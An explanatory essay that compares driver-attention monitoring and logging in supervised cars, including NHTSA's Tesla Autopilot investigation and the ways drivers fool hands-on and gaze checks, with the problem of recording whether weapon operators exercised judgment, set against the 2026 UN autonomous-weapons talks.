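# What driver attention logs can teach about recording the judgment of weapon operators

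## What is an attention log, and what would a weapon operator's record have to prove?

An attention log is a stored, time-stamped record of what engineers treat as signs of attention, such as the force of a hand on a steering wheel, the direction of a gaze or the response to a warning. Carmakers collect these signals in cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises. Governments broadly agree that people must also exercise judgment over attacks in which software helps to find or strike the target, and after a bad strike an investigator will want to know whether anyone did. Carmakers have years of experience recording how a person supervises a machine, but little has been published on how useful that experience is for weapons.

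A driver is on a motorway in a car that keeps its own lane and its distance from the lorry ahead. She glances down at a message. A camera near the wheel detects that her eyes have left the road, and after a few seconds a chime sounds. She looks up and tugs the wheel slightly, and the chime stops. The car may keep a few lines of data recording the time, her gaze, the warning and the tug.

For example, an officer in an operations room might be looking at a building that software has marked as a probable ammunition store. His screen shows a confidence score and an estimate of the number of civilians nearby, and he can approve or reject. He approves after eleven seconds, and the software stores his login and the times when the window opened and when he clicked. In those eleven seconds he may have compared the image with yesterday's, noticed that the lorries outside had gone, and decided that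 the attack was still justified. The software would have stored the same record if he had been thinking about the end of his shift.

The driver's car has supervised driving automation, which means it steers, brakes and accelerates while she must watch the road and remains responsible. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, classifies this as Level 2. The camera and the chime are part of a driver monitoring system, a set of sensors and software that estimates how attentive the driver is and warns her when the estimate falls too low. Resuming control, whether prompted or not, is called a takeover.

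An operator is the person who approves, supervises or can stop a weapon system's engagement of a target. The officer is an operator even if he never touches a weapon. His software is a targeting decision-support system, which recommends targets or assessments to a person who then decides. Such systems are already used in war. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency report, cites the Washington Post's finding that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

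Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention in those tasks. The difference between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons can be small. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that a weapon may use machine learning to detect and classify a target and still not be autonomous, provided that an operator then decides whether to engage.

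### Four claims that a record might support

Someone might open the officer's file to find support for any of four claims: that he was present, that he paid attention, that he understood, or that he made a judgment.

Presence is the easiest to prove. A login or a seat sensor suggests that somebody was at the controls, though a colleague can borrow a login. Attention is harder to prove because it depends partly on what a person is thinking about, and a camera records only their eyes. Gaze is therefore a proxy for attention, which nobody can measure directly.

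Understanding means that the person grasped what the machine was doing and what was likely to follow. The standard account in automation research, which Puscas takes from the engineer Mica Endsley, calls this "situation awareness" and divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A tactical commander might perceive the position of enemy aircraft, comprehend how their number affects his own objectives, and project where they will attack. People can manage the first level and fail at the others. The crew of the USS Vincennes were watching the Iranian airliner they shot down in 1988, but on Puscas's account a badly designed display had given the controllers the false impression that it was descending towards the ship.

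The claim that an officer exercised judgment is stronger still. It means that he formed his own reasoned view, from adequate information, on whether an attack should go ahead, and had the power to act on that view. An officer who understands the display perfectly but approves the attack because the software recommended it has not formed his own view. An officer who has serious doubts but no practical way to refuse is not exercising judgment in this sense either.

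A log can sometimes disprove the claim that the officer exercised judgment. If he was out of the room, he was not paying attention to the screen, and if the image never appeared there, he cannot have judged from it. But a log showing that he was present and attentive does not prove that he exercised judgment, because an attentive person may misunderstand, and a person who understands may defer instead of deciding for himself.

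Some parts of judgment are external, however, and software can record them quite well. It can store the image as the officer saw it, the time he had, and whether the reject button worked. These records describe the conditions under which he could have judged, but they don't establish what view he formed.

### The questions that judgment has to answer

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, determines much of what the officer has to decide. Three of its rules matter most here.

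Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross raises the case of a civilian bus that carried troops for a while. An officer must decide whether the bus has since gone back to carrying ordinary passengers.

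Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule would apply, for example, to an attack on a single mortar crew firing from the roof of an occupied block of flats.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that planners and commanders must take to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, including calling off the attack if the facts change. For example, if the market beside a depot closes at six, planners delay the strike until seven.

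The evidence that remains after an attack differs for each of these questions. An investigator can often establish later what the bus was carrying. Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit, so two conscientious officers looking at the same screen may disagree. Precautions concern both the attack and its alternatives, such as using a smaller bomb or attacking at a later hour. If the officer considered a later hour and rejected it, neither the ruins nor a record of his gaze will show that he did.

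The outcome is also a poor guide to an officer's judgment. He may reason well and strike the wrong building because the intelligence was false, or click without thought and happen to be right. His judgment should be assessed on what he could know beforehand. In a 2021 report, which Puscas reprints in part, the governments negotiating in Geneva described operators and commanders as deciding on "information reasonably available at the time", covering the potential targets, the weapon's capabilities and the context of its use. A useful record would have to preserve that information as it stood before the attack.

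### What governments have asked for

The best-known national standard is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The appropriate level depends on circumstances. Meeting this requirement does not show whether a particular operator exercised such judgment on a particular day.

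Puscas quotes the interface rules from the 2012 version. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and "provide traceable feedback on system status". The machine gives this feedback to the operator, and none of the three rules concerns recording what the operator saw, considered or decided.

The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, and that version was still current when President Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, IANS reported.

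The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called a rolling text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was provisional throughout because the Group treated no part as agreed until the whole text was agreed.

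Its central provision was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. Several measures were meant to secure this:

- A human within a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations.
- Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- States should provide understandable interfaces and train the people who use them.
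- States should take steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking.
- States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, and to act on them.

The December text does not oblige states to log their operators. This could make the duty to investigate hard to meet, because an investigator who has to find out whether automation bias contributed to a strike needs to know what the operator saw and how he dealt with it, and each state could decide for itself whether to keep such a record. The Group had seen a version of this problem earlier, when a chair's summary from April 2021, also in Puscas's annex, listed "methods for assessing the adequacy" of safeguards for human control or judgment as possible future work. The December text contains no such method.

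The draft report that the Chair circulated in July 2026 came somewhat closer. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but the ICRC described these as requirements on "the operation and functioning" of the weapons, so the thing to be traced was the machine. A trace might show that the system classified a vehicle as a tank at two minutes past two, and it would help an investigator reconstruct what the operator had in front of him, but it would not show why he agreed with the classification. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the Group on 1 September, still listed traceability among the elements to preserve.

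Two days later the Chair presented a revised draft. Among other changes, it now required only that the matter *can* be understood, because "an understanding is difficult to ensure", as he explained in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An interface or a manual can meet that requirement even if nobody has understood the matter.

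Larger cuts came on the last day. A United Nations transcript shows that the Chair stopped the clock on the evening of 4 September and that delegates finished early on the 5th. Official accounts therefore give the earlier date. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the result, which is not binding, as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

A good deal survived. In den Bosch summarised the adopted report the following week, in a meeting that the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. By his account it contains:

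- a characterisation of the weapons;
- prohibitions and regulations under humanitarian law;
- a requirement of control and human judgment, with some specification of how people exercise it;
- measures to reduce risk;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Whether a system is characterised as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and on who picks the targets. The Chair put on record that a system still counts as autonomous if it chooses objects itself within a general class of targets. He contrasted this with a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the attacking personnel have picked out themselves.

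The final version dropped traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it also dropped predictability, reliability and explainability, along with the references to ethical considerations and to design and development. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

Another deletion may matter more for proof. According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that the two delegations also removed a provision requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. A state can record who carried out such a review, when, and with what materials. It is harder to tie a general requirement of judgment and control to a particular moment.

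Several governments wanted that latitude. The United States sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye stated for the record at the United Nations that the references to judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. There is still no agreement on who in the chain of command should exercise that judgment.

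Anews reported that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, agreed on a two-year process in which a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC said it regretted that the conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### How far the UN's own research took the comparison with cars

Ioana Puscas wrote her study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advises the same governments. The study examines the interface, meaning the screens, controls and alerts through which an operator monitors a weapon and can override it. She looks at cars because their makers have worked hard over the past decade to keep automated systems controllable, and she draws two main lessons from them.

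One parallel concerns drivers who believe their car is more automated than it is at that moment. Puscas cites research by Flemisch and colleagues, which found that this mistake leads to crashes at levels between partial and high automation. She compares this with the Patriot incidents of 2003, in which a US Army missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and too little training to use that time well. The parallel is reasonable up to a point, because in both cases a person had formal authority over a machine whose limits they did not understand.

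The other lesson is about monitoring the operator. Car interfaces can adapt to the individual, for instance by prompting a young driver to pay more attention, and Puscas expects more automated cars to need more data from the driver, including biometric data. Parrish Hanna, one of the experts she interviewed, said that "now you as an operator need to be monitored". She finds similar ideas in military research, mostly exploratory. Researchers have used eye movements to estimate mental workload in air traffic control simulations. A future system might monitor an operator's state continuously or check that stress has not distorted his inputs.

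She argues that people cannot sustain attention indefinitely in a supervisory role and that it is unreasonable to expect them to, and she does not present monitoring as a cure. The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because an operator who has rarely seen it fail is less likely to notice when it does. Alerts that prompt a check may help a little. Her remedy, taken from her interview with Endsley, is to give operators meaningful tasks, which changes the job rather than the sensors.

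In all of this, the interface uses the data while the operator is working. Puscas does not propose using attention logs as evidence afterward, and her driving examples concern control of a vehicle, where the driver's aim is seldom in doubt. She does not infer from them that a similar log could prove an officer weighed civilian harm against military advantage, and her study does not directly test that inference. A chime can rouse a drowsy operator even if nobody records it, but an investigator who arrives six months later needs stored data that bear on the decision to attack.

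## What do cars record about the person supervising them?

A car's monitoring system measures the driver many times a second, but the car keeps few of those measurements. Storing them for someone to read later is a separate step, called logging, and a car can monitor its driver all day without logging anything.

The main international standard for supervised driving automation is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree common rules for vehicles. It requires cars to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether her eyes are on the road. UNECE concedes in the introduction that this monitoring looks for physical signs and is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

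UNECE defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. A log entry of "disengaged" therefore records the software's determination, and an investigator has to know how the software made it.

### How each signal becomes a value

Many cars use a sensor that electric power steering already needs to infer whether the driver is holding the wheel. When the driver turns the wheel against the resistance of the tyres, a thin metal rod in the steering column, called the torsion bar, twists slightly. The sensor measures the twist, and the steering computer converts it into torque, the turning force on the wheel. Software filters out shaking from the road and checks whether enough force remains. The result may be a single value, hands on or hands off.

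A driver can hold the wheel properly and still fail this test. If her hands rest evenly on both sides, they produce almost no net torque, and on a straight road she has no reason to turn the wheel. The car then warns her by mistake, and she learns to tug the wheel to prevent it. The car can also detect hands that aren't there, because a knee, a rut in the road, or a weight someone has hung on the wheel can turn it.

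With touch sensing, the driver doesn't have to tug the wheel. The maker puts a conductive layer under the rim's covering and applies a small voltage. A hand close to the layer changes its capacitance, meaning the charge it holds at that voltage, and a controller measures the change. If the layer is divided into separate strips, the controller can also estimate where the hands are.

Gloves probably make it harder for a steering wheel's touch sensor to detect the driver's hands. Euro NCAP, a European body that tests and rates new cars, addresses a similar problem with dashboard controls. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) accepts touch controls in place of buttons only if they respond to cold, dry, dirty or gloved fingers. The wheel sensor may also mistake a bare forearm resting on the rim for a hand. Even a correct reading shows only that the driver is touching the wheel,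 which she can do while watching a film.

To track gaze, a car needs a camera, usually mounted on the steering column, by the mirror or in the windscreen pillar. It films the driver's face under infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and fits them to a model of a head to work out head pose, the direction the face points. It then locates the pupils, often using the infrared lamps' reflections on the eyes, and estimates where the eyes point. Finally, it assigns the gaze to the zone that a line in that direction meets, such as the road, a mirror or the driver's lap.

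Each step discards information. An image of a woman reading a message from her sister might end up as the value "lap, four seconds".

Euro NCAP's testers distinguish two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement, the head turns first and the eyes follow. In a "lizard" movement, the eyes drop while the face stays forward, so a car that can track the head but not the eyes will miss it. Lizard movements are harder to detect and also quicker. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows a test driver 0.16 seconds to complete one, compared with 0.48 seconds for an owl movement.

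Euro NCAP requires the driver-facing camera to work when the driver has a face mask or a long beard, but not when the driver wears dark sunglasses, a hat or thick eyelash make-up, has a fringe over the eyes, or grips the top of the wheel. If any of these stops the system from working, it only has to notify the driver within ten seconds. To an investigator, a gap in the gaze data could mean either that the driver was distracted or that something such as a baseball cap blocked the camera.

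Cameras also raise false alarms. In Euro NCAP's road tests, the driver notes every irrelevant warning by hand, and Euro NCAP can withhold points from a feature that drivers would find seriously annoying or unacceptable.

The same camera measures the gap between the eyelids and times how long the eyes stay closed. Euro NCAP treats a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and three seconds or more as sleep. After six seconds, a car may class the driver as unresponsive. The system has to work for drivers whose eyes normally open anywhere from 6 to 12 millimetres, since software tuned to wide eyes could misclassify narrow ones as drowsy.

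Drowsiness is harder to detect because it builds up while the eyes are still open. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that detect it by the time a driver is above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. The ground truth is therefore self-reported. None of this detects a driver who is wide awake but thinking about something else.

A response to a warning combines two readings, the time of the warning and the time of the action that the software accepts as an answer. UNECE sets a different answer for each type of warning. The driver answers a hands-on request by putting a hand on the wheel, and an eyes-on request by looking back at the road, a look that may need to last only a fifth of a second. Only the most urgent alert requires her to steer the car herself. A quick response is good evidence that she noticed the warning, but much weaker evidence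 that she then looked properly at the traffic.

An absence of warnings is just as hard to interpret. If a car both warns and intervenes, Euro NCAP lets the carmaker suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. An hour without logged warnings may therefore mean that the driver was attentive or only that she had acknowledged a warning earlier in the journey.

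A driver can take over with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. Under Regulation 171, she must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five litres of water. If she brakes harder than the car is braking, its speed control turns off until she turns it back on, but if she presses the accelerator, speed control resumes afterward. The system may also let her make a small steering correction, such as around a pothole, without switching off. Two makers could therefore count different numbers of takeovers on the same drive, and neither count would show why she took over.

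### From a glance to a lockout

Suppose the driver on the motorway looks down at a phone in her lap. She is doing 110 km/h with the assistance on and both hands on the wheel. The original version of Regulation 171 sets the latest moment for each step, though a maker may act sooner or skip a stage:

- **0 seconds.** Her gaze leaves the road, and the software starts counting.
- **5 seconds.** The car shows an eyes-on request, normally with a sound or vibration as well. She has travelled about 150 metres.
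- **8 seconds.** The request becomes more intense, and a sound or vibration is now compulsory.
- **13 seconds.** A direct control alert instructs her to take over the steering at once.
- **18 seconds.** The car treats her as unavailable and starts bringing itself to a safe stop. If it has held its speed, she has covered some 550 metres since she looked down.

She isn't locked out yet. The maker must block the assistance no later than the second of these stops caused by prolonged inattention, and the block lasts until she switches the car off and starts it again.

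The time limits are longer for hands. If the driver lets go of the wheel but keeps watching the road, the car can wait ten seconds before it prompts her to put her hands back, and another ten before it adds a sound or vibration.

Short glances away complicate the count, because each look back at the road could reset it. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated glances but lets them choose the method. Euro NCAP is more specific and defines a driver as distracted if her glances away add up to ten seconds within any thirty.

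EU law requires a separate distraction warning that covers ordinary driving too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), it has applied to new types of vehicle since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since July 2026. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) set the thresholds. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds, down to 20 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Looking down means, roughly, gazing more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as at a lap or a gear lever.

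At 110 km/h, this warning would come a second and a half before the one in the sequence above. But the European Commission lets carmakers design it to switch off automatically while driving assistance is active, if the assistance has its own suitable monitoring. Together, the two sets of rules allow a car to warn its driver later when the car is steering than when the driver is steering.

A log's reliability also depends on how its thresholds were tested. In the EU's spot checks, the default test driver has no facial hair and wears no glasses, hat or mask. A system can pass with such a driver and do worse with one who has a beard and glasses, although the manufacturer may choose to include drivers like that in the tests.

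Other countries are likely to see similar rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), the UN's vehicle forum has adopted UN Regulation 183, a distraction-warning regulation based on the EU's.

A UN committee adopted the "02 series" of amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes better monitoring of driver disengagement, but also periods when the car need not prompt the driver to hold the wheel, and manoeuvres it may start by itself off motorways. Norway welcomed the monitoring but objected that the other changes might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

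The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, made a more basic objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The main safeguard in hands-off driving is a check that the driver is looking ahead, but eye tracking cannot determine whether her mind is elsewhere. Logs of hands-off driving also have to rely almost entirely on gaze, because torque and touch lose most of their value as signs of supervision when the driver need not hold the wheel.

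### What the car keeps

In Europe, an investigator might not be able to recover the gaze data from those eighteen seconds, because the law may have required the car to delete it.

Article 6 of the EU's General Safety Regulation bars warning systems for drowsiness, attention and distraction from continuously recording or retaining data beyond what they need for their purpose. The systems must work in a closed loop, give third parties no access to the data at any time, and ensure that the data are "immediately deleted after processing". The European Commission repeats the closed-loop rule for distraction warnings and adds that the system, which detects where the driver is looking, must not identify her from her face.

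It is less clear how far the deletion rule applies to supervised driving automation. The main text of Regulation 171 has no matching rule, and the EU distraction warning may be off while the assistance runs. On one reading, a carmaker could keep gaze data from the assistance system's own monitor, subject to ordinary data-protection law. On another, the stricter rule applies because the same camera serves both functions. A cautious carmaker might well delete all of the data.

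This rule still allows event data recorders because they serve a different purpose. Under the EU's technical rules, published on EUR-Lex, their only purpose is to store critical information from shortly before, during and just after a collision. According to the European Commission, they have been mandatory in new types of car and van since July 2022 and in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The requirement was extended to new types of bus and lorry in January 2026.

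Such a recorder stores data like speed, braking and the state of the car's safety systems. The General Safety Regulation does not list gaze among the data to be recorded. It also forbids the recorder to store anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. If the driver looks at her phone for eighteen seconds and hits nothing, the recorder will normally keep no record of the look. If she hits the lorry, it may show that she braked late, but not what she was looking at.

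UN Regulation 157 comes closest to a proper attention log, but for a different kind of car. It governs automated lane-keeping systems at SAE Level 3, in which the driver may stop watching the road until the car asks her to take over again. These cars must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which time-stamps events including:

- activation of the system;
- deactivation, and whether she did it by button, steering wheel or pedal;
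- requests to take over, with the reason;
- emergency manoeuvres, and stops that the car makes when she doesn't respond;
- serious failures and detected collisions.

The storage is meant to show whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment. The system may ask the driver to take over because she seems unavailable, so the storage may hold a conclusion about her state without the gaze data behind it.

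In June 2026 the UN forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the regulation also requires vehicles to carry data recording systems. The strictest logging requirements therefore apply to cars whose drivers have the least to supervise.

For supervised cars, UNECE asks makers for reports instead. A maker must notify the approval authority of any serious crash it learns of if the assistance was on at the time or in the five seconds before. Once a year it must also report fleet totals, including the distance driven with the system active and how many times cars treated a driver as unavailable. The 2026 amendments, as reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, add a count of certain shutdowns "while the driver is detected to be disengaged". These totals could show an authority that drivers of a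 particular model often stop paying attention, but not what an individual driver was doing at a given time.

A maker could hardly compile such totals without collecting data from its cars. Within data-protection law, it largely decides what else to gather over the mobile network, and it can change this with a software update. Some makers collect warnings, pedal positions or short video clips. Collection can also miss crashes. When the US road-safety regulator closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that the company received data mainly from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and only if the car's antenna and connection still worked.

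American makers must report crashes involving these systems to that regulator, which can order recalls. ETSC complains that Europe has no central agency to do the same.

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol gives driver monitoring 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement. Cars earn these points by detecting the driver's state and then warning the driver or intervening, and they get none for keeping a record.

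| Signal | What engineers infer | Record kept | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Hands on the wheel | No general duty; maker's choice | Light or even grip; a knee or a hung weight |
| Touch on the rim | A hand on the wheel | No general duty; maker's choice | Gloves; a hand that rests there out of habit |
| Head pose and gaze | Eyes on the road | Deleted after use in EU distraction warnings; unclear for assistance | Dark glasses, hats; eyes ahead, mind elsewhere |
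| Eyelid closure | Drowsiness or sleep | Deleted after use in EU drowsiness warnings; unclear for assistance | Wakeful inattention |
| Response to a warning | She noticed it | Yearly fleet total of drivers classed as unavailable | Reflex; suppressed warnings |
| Takeover | She resumed control | Time-stamp at Level 3; pedal use around a crash | Her reason |

### The same signals at a weapon console

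No published standard matches these signals to those of a weapon console, so this comparison is an inference. Input events, such as key presses and mouse movements, are the closest equivalent to torque and touch on a steering wheel, and they suggest that somebody was working at the console. An eye tracker under the officer's monitor would correspond to the camera in the car. It could be more precise, because software can log exactly what is on each part of a screen, and it might show that the officer never looked at the estimate of civilians nearby.

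Cars have no close equivalent to a record of which screens an officer opened. A driver sees most of what she needs through the windscreen, but an officer often has to request information. If he opened yesterday's image of the building before he approved the strike, the software could store the request. That would be some evidence that he was checking the recommendation, though he could have opened the image and ignored it.

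Approving an attack is similar to confirming a lane change in cars that propose one and wait for the driver's agreement. UNECE requires the car to give her enough time, and forbids it to start the manoeuvre if she doesn't confirm or if a disengagement warning is active. A weapon console could likewise refuse an approval from an officer whose eyes were shut, and its log would then show that he was awake when he clicked. Aborting an attack is similar to taking over from the car. A log of aborts would show when the officer stopped an attack, but not why.

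Some military systems record part of this. The US Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes case used tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes showed that the airliner had in fact been climbing, and they preserved some of what operators had entered at their consoles. After an American helicopter strike on a convoy killed civilians in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, investigators also had transcripts of what the drone crew watching the convoy had said to one another.

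Much less is public about the targeting decision-support systems in use now. They probably store logins and approvals, which are ordinary records for such software and help a military establish who authorised a strike, but armed forces seldom publish their log formats. People outside the forces that use these systems mostly don't know whether they also store aborted attacks or the screens an officer opened before deciding. Gaze is the least likely to be recorded. Outside the research that Puscas describes, there is no public evidence that any armed force routinely logs where an operator looks before approving an attack.

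## How have drivers and manufacturers satisfied the monitor without the attention?

A driver can end a warning by paying attention again, or by giving the sensor any input the software counts as attention. The second usually takes less effort, and many drivers soon learn how to do it.

In an ordinary car, a driver keeps making small steering corrections because she is watching the road, so torque on the wheel is a fair proxy for watching. Supervised driving automation weakens this connection because the car makes most of the corrections itself. The driver then has a new reason to move the wheel, because doing so prevents a warning from the monitoring system. Once enough drivers move it for that reason, the log shows much the same torque for attentive and inattentive drivers.

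This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down when an authority uses it to control people. This can happen even when nobody is dishonest, because an attentive driver who tugs the wheel only to prevent false warnings leaves the same trace as one who tugs it while watching a film.

### Nudges, weights and covered cameras

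A driver can satisfy the monitor by resting a hand on the wheel while she reads her phone and pulling slightly whenever a prompt appears. She still has to be awake and notice the prompt. A weight hung on the wheel removes that requirement because it supplies torque constantly. AgriNews (2023) reported that some drivers found Tesla's check for hands on the wheel easy to fool.

A weight on the steering wheel might be detectable in the log, since it probably pulls more steadily than a hand. A carmaker could program the car to reject steady torque, but an inattentive driver could still satisfy the monitor by nudging the wheel.

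Drivers also defeat cameras. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), a Russian summary of an NBC News investigation, describes Tesla owners who wear sunglasses so that the camera cannot follow their eyes, and others who cover it with an object or a photograph. A log may not show whether a driver wore sunglasses to block the camera or because of the sun.

Manufacturers can also relax the check themselves. In July 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent Tesla a special order demanding information. *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe* (Dnistran, 2023) reported that the regulator had learned of a configuration of Autopilot, Tesla's supervised driving automation, that let people drive "for extended periods" without a prompt to apply torque. NHTSA feared that more drivers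 would try to activate this configuration now that the public knew about it. Tesla had until 25 August to reply or face fines of up to $26,315 a day.

A car set up this way could produce a log with hardly any hands-on warnings. A reader who did not know about the setting might think the driver was exemplary.

### What investigators found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, at first because of eleven incidents involving Teslas using Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22-002). By then, according to Insurance Journal (2022), it had evidence that drivers in most of the crashes under review had complied with Tesla's alert strategy. NHTSA later asked Tesla for the evidence justifying how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning.

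It closed the investigation in April 2024. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary, covers 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them and kept 467. A longer account, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives the breakdown:

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept:** front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
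| **Kept:** lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| **Kept:** driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 | None listed |
| **Set aside:** other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| **Set aside:** not enough information | 131 | 4 |
| **Set aside:** unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| **Set aside:** test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| **Set aside:** other | 37 | None listed |

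NHTSA judged that in 211 frontal collisions, an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These collisions killed 14 people and injured 49. Across the whole investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role.

Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal collisions to measure how long the hazard had been in view. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. A car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres in ten seconds. In eight crashes the driver had less than two seconds, and the regulator claims only that a prompt reaction could have made the impact less severe in those cases.

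The investigators also used event data recorders and vehicle logs from 135 incidents to examine what drivers did before impact. In 82% of the incidents the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78% the same was true of steering.

NHTSA concluded that many of these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". An attention log limited to those criteria would have recorded them as engaged. To establish that they were not, investigators had to find out from outside the monitoring system when the lorry or the parked fire engine came into view, and compare the driver's inputs with that moment.

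This finding is limited evidence of gaming because NHTSA does not report how many of the drivers deliberately tricked the sensor. Some may have held the wheel in good faith while thinking about something else. The sample also consists of crashes, so it can't show how often drivers in general satisfied the monitor without paying attention. Still, it shows that drivers could meet the criteria and miss a hazard that had been in plain sight for ten seconds.

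### Weak checks in a car that invited confidence

NHTSA put part of the blame on the system, which was easy to switch on and did much of the driving but did little to ensure that drivers stayed engaged. Drivers who saw the car handle bend after bend would tend to trust it, and the only check on them was a sensor they could satisfy with one hand. NHTSA called the resulting misuse foreseeable and the crashes avoidable.

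NHTSA compared Tesla with other makers of supervised systems and found it "an industry outlier". One reason was the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors tended to use words like "assist". Another was that Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the course by hand, and then switched its steering off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves.

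This design probably encouraged drivers to practise a movement that was useless for driving. The torque sensor triggered a warning if they pulled the wheel too lightly, and too strong a pull cancelled the automatic steering, so the most convenient movement was a tug in between that had no effect on where the car went.

Cancelling the automatic steering by accident was dangerous because the speed control stayed on. NHTSA analysed 446 crashes in detail and attributed 55 to drivers who had apparently turned off the steering without realising it. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than five seconds later. A log of such a crash might show a takeover moments before impact, although the driver did not know she had taken over.

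### A recall that reached nearly every car

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads, and sent them new software over the air. Tesla said in its filing that it did not agree with the regulator's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May 2024, lists five changes:

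- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this option, an accidental steering override also turns off the speed control, so the car slows noticeably.
- The car demanded more attention near traffic lights and similar controls off the motorway.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after she switched Autopilot on.
- It suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether it could use a cabin camera.
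- On two models, the warning text was larger and higher on the screen.

By then NHTSA already doubted the remedy and had opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal collisions. Its test centre had also compared cars before and after the update with the cabin camera obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change the setting while driving. After the recall, Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that was supposed to follow activation.

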